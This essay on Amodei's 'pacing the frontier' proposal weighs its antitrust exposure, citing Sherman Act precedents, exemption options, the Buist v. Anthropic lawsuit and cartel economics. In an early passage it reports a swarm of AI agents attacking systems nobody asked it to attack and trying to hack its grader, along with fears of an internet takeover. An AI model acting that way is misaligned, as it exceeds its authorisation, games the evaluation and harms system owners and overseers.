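However, such an agreement would hurt different people than a licensing rule would. Licences could shut out a small developer, but a slowdown among the leaders would give it a chance to catch up if it didn't slow down too. The main losers would be customers waiting for better models. So it makes little sense to call the plan a "moat" unless it also binds companies that never agreed to it.

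### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei asked companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. They would keep training new models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

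He gave two reasons. The first was that AI was starting to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, which he believed had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the "grader" evaluating them. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

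The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the same sort of access as its employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress.
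3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Others used the phrase "pacing the frontier" before Amodei did. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such pacing. Many of the signatories probably own shares in their employers. Still, an open letter signed by so many employees would be an unlikely way to organize a plot to restrain trade.

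The evaluators are supposed to make the promises verifiable. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. METR could report that a company had broken its promise, but it couldn't fine anyone.

Evaluators who worked inside several companies would also learn a great deal about each one's plans. Railroad offices passed Standard Oil information about its competitors' shipments. An evaluator could similarly reveal to one company when a rival's next model was due, so the companies would need a strict rule against sharing such information.

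Amodei expected antitrust law to hinder the second step. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes him as wanting the US government to mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them. To enable them, officials would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but they would not have to take part.

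### How the other companies replied

Altman replied the same day. He agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, said it had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, and promised evaluators the same access. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his reply. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, also agreed that day.

Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

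Meta had already publicly opposed any review before release. An agreement without Meta would leave out a company with plenty of money to take advantage of the other companies' restraint.

Amodei wanted a waiver and Altman saw no need to wait for one, but they may have been thinking of different activities. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) complains that "no one knows what that means". Two companies run little legal risk if they test each other's models for dangerous behaviour, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but a large one if they agree on how much better next year's models may be.

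### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 law behind the 1911 ruling against Standard Oil, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can slow down by itself without violating this rule, but an agreement among competitors to slow down together might violate it.

Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit how much they sell. The companies can't defend such an agreement by showing that it did no harm. For most other agreements, courts use the "rule of reason", weighing the damage to competition against any benefits to it.

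Agreements to innovate more slowly are rarer, but governments have taken action against them. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back pollution controls. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers were accused of holding back technology that protected people, whereas Amodei wants to hold back technology that he thinks endangers them. But in both cases customers lose the benefit of companies competing to make better products.

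Judges have been unsympathetic to the argument that competition is dangerous. An association of American engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering leads to unsafe buildings and bridges. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a defence "based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". It thought Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that anyone who wanted an exception should ask Congress. Amodei's case for pacing, that commercial rivalry makes companies careless, closely resembles the engineers' argument.

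Companies have more freedom to set safety standards together, if they do it fairly. The companies in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) did not. American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring learned that a private fire-safety association might approve plastic pipe in its model code, which many states adopted as law. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, which they said was a fire hazard. Plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers had broken none of the association's rules, but the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against them. Of these cases, this one looks most like what Sacks accuses Anthropic of doing, and existing antitrust law was enough to punish it.

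Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an antitrust investigation may also deter AI companies from joint safety testing, sharing information or pooling resources, even when the benefit is clear. An outright pause would carry more legal risk. After the Anthropic Institute raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, Felstead (2026) cautioned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it.

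### What an exemption would change

Only Congress can give the AI companies complete protection from antitrust suits. The Justice Department can tell a company in a "business review letter" that it does not intend to sue over a plan, but customers and competitors could still sue, and if they won they would receive three times their losses.

Congress has granted antitrust exemptions before, with mixed results. Under the Defense Production Act, companies that coordinate in an emergency get a defence against antitrust suits. The government must sponsor their agreement and run the meetings, and the attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would work. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic.

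The Reed-Bulwinkle Act of 1948 is less encouraging, because it shows that government supervision doesn't protect customers if the supervisor accepts high prices. Congress passed it over President Truman's veto to let railroads and trucking companies agree on their rates, as long as the Interstate Commerce Commission approved the arrangements. The commission supervised what amounted to legal price-fixing for three decades, until Congress cut the exemption back in 1980.

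If a law ordered developers to slow down, they would not need an antitrust exemption, because they would be obeying the government, not each other. In November Amodei moved toward this position by asking for legislation that included a speed limit on AI-driven development. He also wrote that complying with such a law should not protect a company from being sued for harm, a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A legal limit is much easier to defend against the charge of forming a cartel, but it is more open to the charge of regulatory capture because it would also apply to companies that disagreed with it.

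### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four AI users from Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and that this made their subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages, an order to stop the alleged coordination and a jury trial, and they hope to represent subscribers across the country.

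The plaintiffs have no leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the proposal, the other executives' replies as the acceptance, and Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work as the confirmation. *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026) reports that they also allege the coordination began to take shape months earlier.

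The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that he knew the plan was legally risky, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. The first inference is weak because a careful executive with a lawful plan would also ask about the law. Punishing him for asking would discourage others from doing so. Altman's statement helps the plaintiffs more, but he was talking about starting safety work, and they still have to show that this work included an agreement to slow down.

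Public statements can help get an antitrust case started. In 2015 passengers sued four US airlines whose executives had repeatedly told investors about the importance of "capacity discipline", meaning not adding too many seats. The judge let the case go ahead, and American later settled for $45 million and Southwest for $15 million, both without admitting wrongdoing. The passengers also had years of data on seats and fares, whereas the AI subscribers sued before a slowdown could have had much effect on anything they had bought.

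The plaintiffs will have other difficulties. If nobody knows what pacing means, it is hard to say what the companies agreed to. Altman promised to give evaluators access, which does not by itself delay a model. To calculate damages, the plaintiffs would have to estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the alleged agreement. Companies also have a right to lobby together for regulation, as the Supreme Court held in the *Pennington* coal case. The plaintiffs accept this, and they do not object to the companies asking for an antitrust exemption.

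As Stan points out, the plaintiffs also do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They don't need to, because an agreement to restrict competition can be illegal even if everyone who made it was sincere. A verdict for the plaintiffs would therefore prove little about whether Amodei believes what he says. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, seems to share some of Amodei's fears. He said that AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies controlled safety through private agreements.

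On 3 October the case was still at an early stage. The court had not yet certified a class, which would allow the four plaintiffs to sue on behalf of other subscribers (Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

### Opposition in Washington

President Trump rejected the September appeals for regulation and claimed that efforts to limit AI were part of a "conspiracy". In October the companies' request for an exemption was no more successful. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a "broad exemption" that would let them slow development together.

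Amodei did not use the word "broad", and in public he described a narrow waiver. If the companies privately asked for more than that, it would be good evidence against them, and the wording of the request would show whether they did. The "moat-digging" criticism is weaker, because an exemption for the leaders would not by itself stop a startup or a Chinese developer from going as fast as it liked.

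Antimonopoly writers have attacked the request from the other side of politics. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". But they do not want to stop the companies from discussing safety, and they suggest a way to structure such talks until Washington provides real leadership. If existing law allows useful talks, the companies have to explain what else they need permission for. Amodei has part of an answer, because existing law probably doesn't let companies agree on a common limit on progress.

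Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argues that pacing may be sincere but would also benefit the leading labs by giving them time to reduce the "overhangs" that rapid model improvement creates. Dean Ball's point about release schedules suggests that a slower race would also give each developer longer to recover a model's cost before competitors catch up.

### Would a cartel hold?

Cartels tend to fall apart because each member can gain by cheating. Suppose a developer earns K a year while everyone keeps the agreement, B in the year it secretly breaks it, and R a year once the others find out and start racing again. If it values a dollar next year at δ dollars today, keeping the agreement is worth K ÷ (1 − δ), and breaking it is worth B + δR ÷ (1 − δ). It will keep the agreement only if

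δ ≥ (B − K) ÷ (B − R)

With invented figures of $10 billion for K, $16 billion for B and $8 billion for R, δ has to be at least 0.75, so a company that values next year's dollar at 90 cents would keep its word. But if AI can build better AI, a year's secret lead might be worth far more. If B is $48 billion, δ has to be at least 0.95, and the same company would cheat. Cheating would be even more attractive if the lead lasted after the others found out.

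This is a good reason to doubt both that the companies could sustain a secret slowdown for profit and that a voluntary slowdown for safety would last. Embedded evaluators would help sustain either kind, because a company that expects to be caught within a month has much less to gain from cheating. In Granitz and Klein's account, Standard Oil deterred cheating among the railroads by punishing any that carried more than its share of the oil.

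Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), found that cartels lasted about five years on average across a range of studies, though many collapsed within a year. Five years would be a very long time in AI, but companies outside the agreement could ruin it much sooner. Meta and the Chinese developers have the means and the motive to do so.

### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

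A safety agreement and a cartel could both involve slower progress, shared rules and inspectors. They should differ in other ways:

| Feature of a safety agreement | Amodei's plan in September | Amodei's principles in November |
|---|---|---|
| The government supervises it | Only partly: officials permit the talks but need not attend | Yes, through federal law |
| Any developer can join on equal terms | Partly: it is for frontier developers in democratic countries | The law would decide who is covered |
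| It puts no limits on prices or customers | Yes: it concerns safety and the rate of progress | Yes |
| Published triggers decide when to slow down | Partly: models need time to become safe, but the three steps contain no figures | Partly: a speed limit applies to AI that builds AI |
| It has an expiry date | None in the three steps | None among the five principles |
| The leaders lose by it | No: Amodei wants to preserve their commercial advantage | Possibly, if the speed limit affects them most |

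The absence of price limits is only partly reassuring, because companies that stop competing on quality may not need to fix prices. If the danger is as urgent as Amodei believes, an expiry date on the exemption would be a small burden on the companies. They could show at each renewal that the danger had not passed, which is a case a cartel would want to avoid making.

The last row is probably the best evidence about motives. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Someone worried about a race would want coordination because no company will slow down if it expects to be overtaken, but a market leader that wanted to stay in front would want it too.

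Who gains from an agreement can depend on how it measures progress. Larsen and Dean (2026) make one of the most concrete proposals in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, an independent auditor would check the figures, and the companies would shift some of that power away from making models more capable. In their example, a company cuts the share it uses to improve models from 64 percent to 19 percent and raises the share it uses to serve customers from 19 percent to 51 percent. Customers would wait longer for better models but get much more use of the current ones. This counts in the plan's favour, because an ordinary cartel sells less. Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter version, which would cap the share used to improve models at 15 percent from January 2027, would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year. They want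 governments to use that year to set up something more durable.

A cap on each company's share would nevertheless favour the leader. Suppose it has a million chips and uses 64 percent of them for this research, while a challenger has 100,000 and uses 90 percent. The leader has 640,000 chips at work to the challenger's 90,000, about seven times as many. Under a 15 percent cap it has 150,000 to 15,000, or ten times as many, and the challenger can no longer make up ground by devoting more of its chips to research. If the limit were instead 50,000 chips for every company, the two would be level. (The numbers of chips are invented.)

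The fixed limit would restrain the leader at least as much as the percentage limit and would take away its advantage. It would also let the challenger do more research, so legislators would have to set it low enough to keep total progress safe. A leader that objected to the fixed limit only because competitors might catch up would be defending its position, whatever it believed about the danger.
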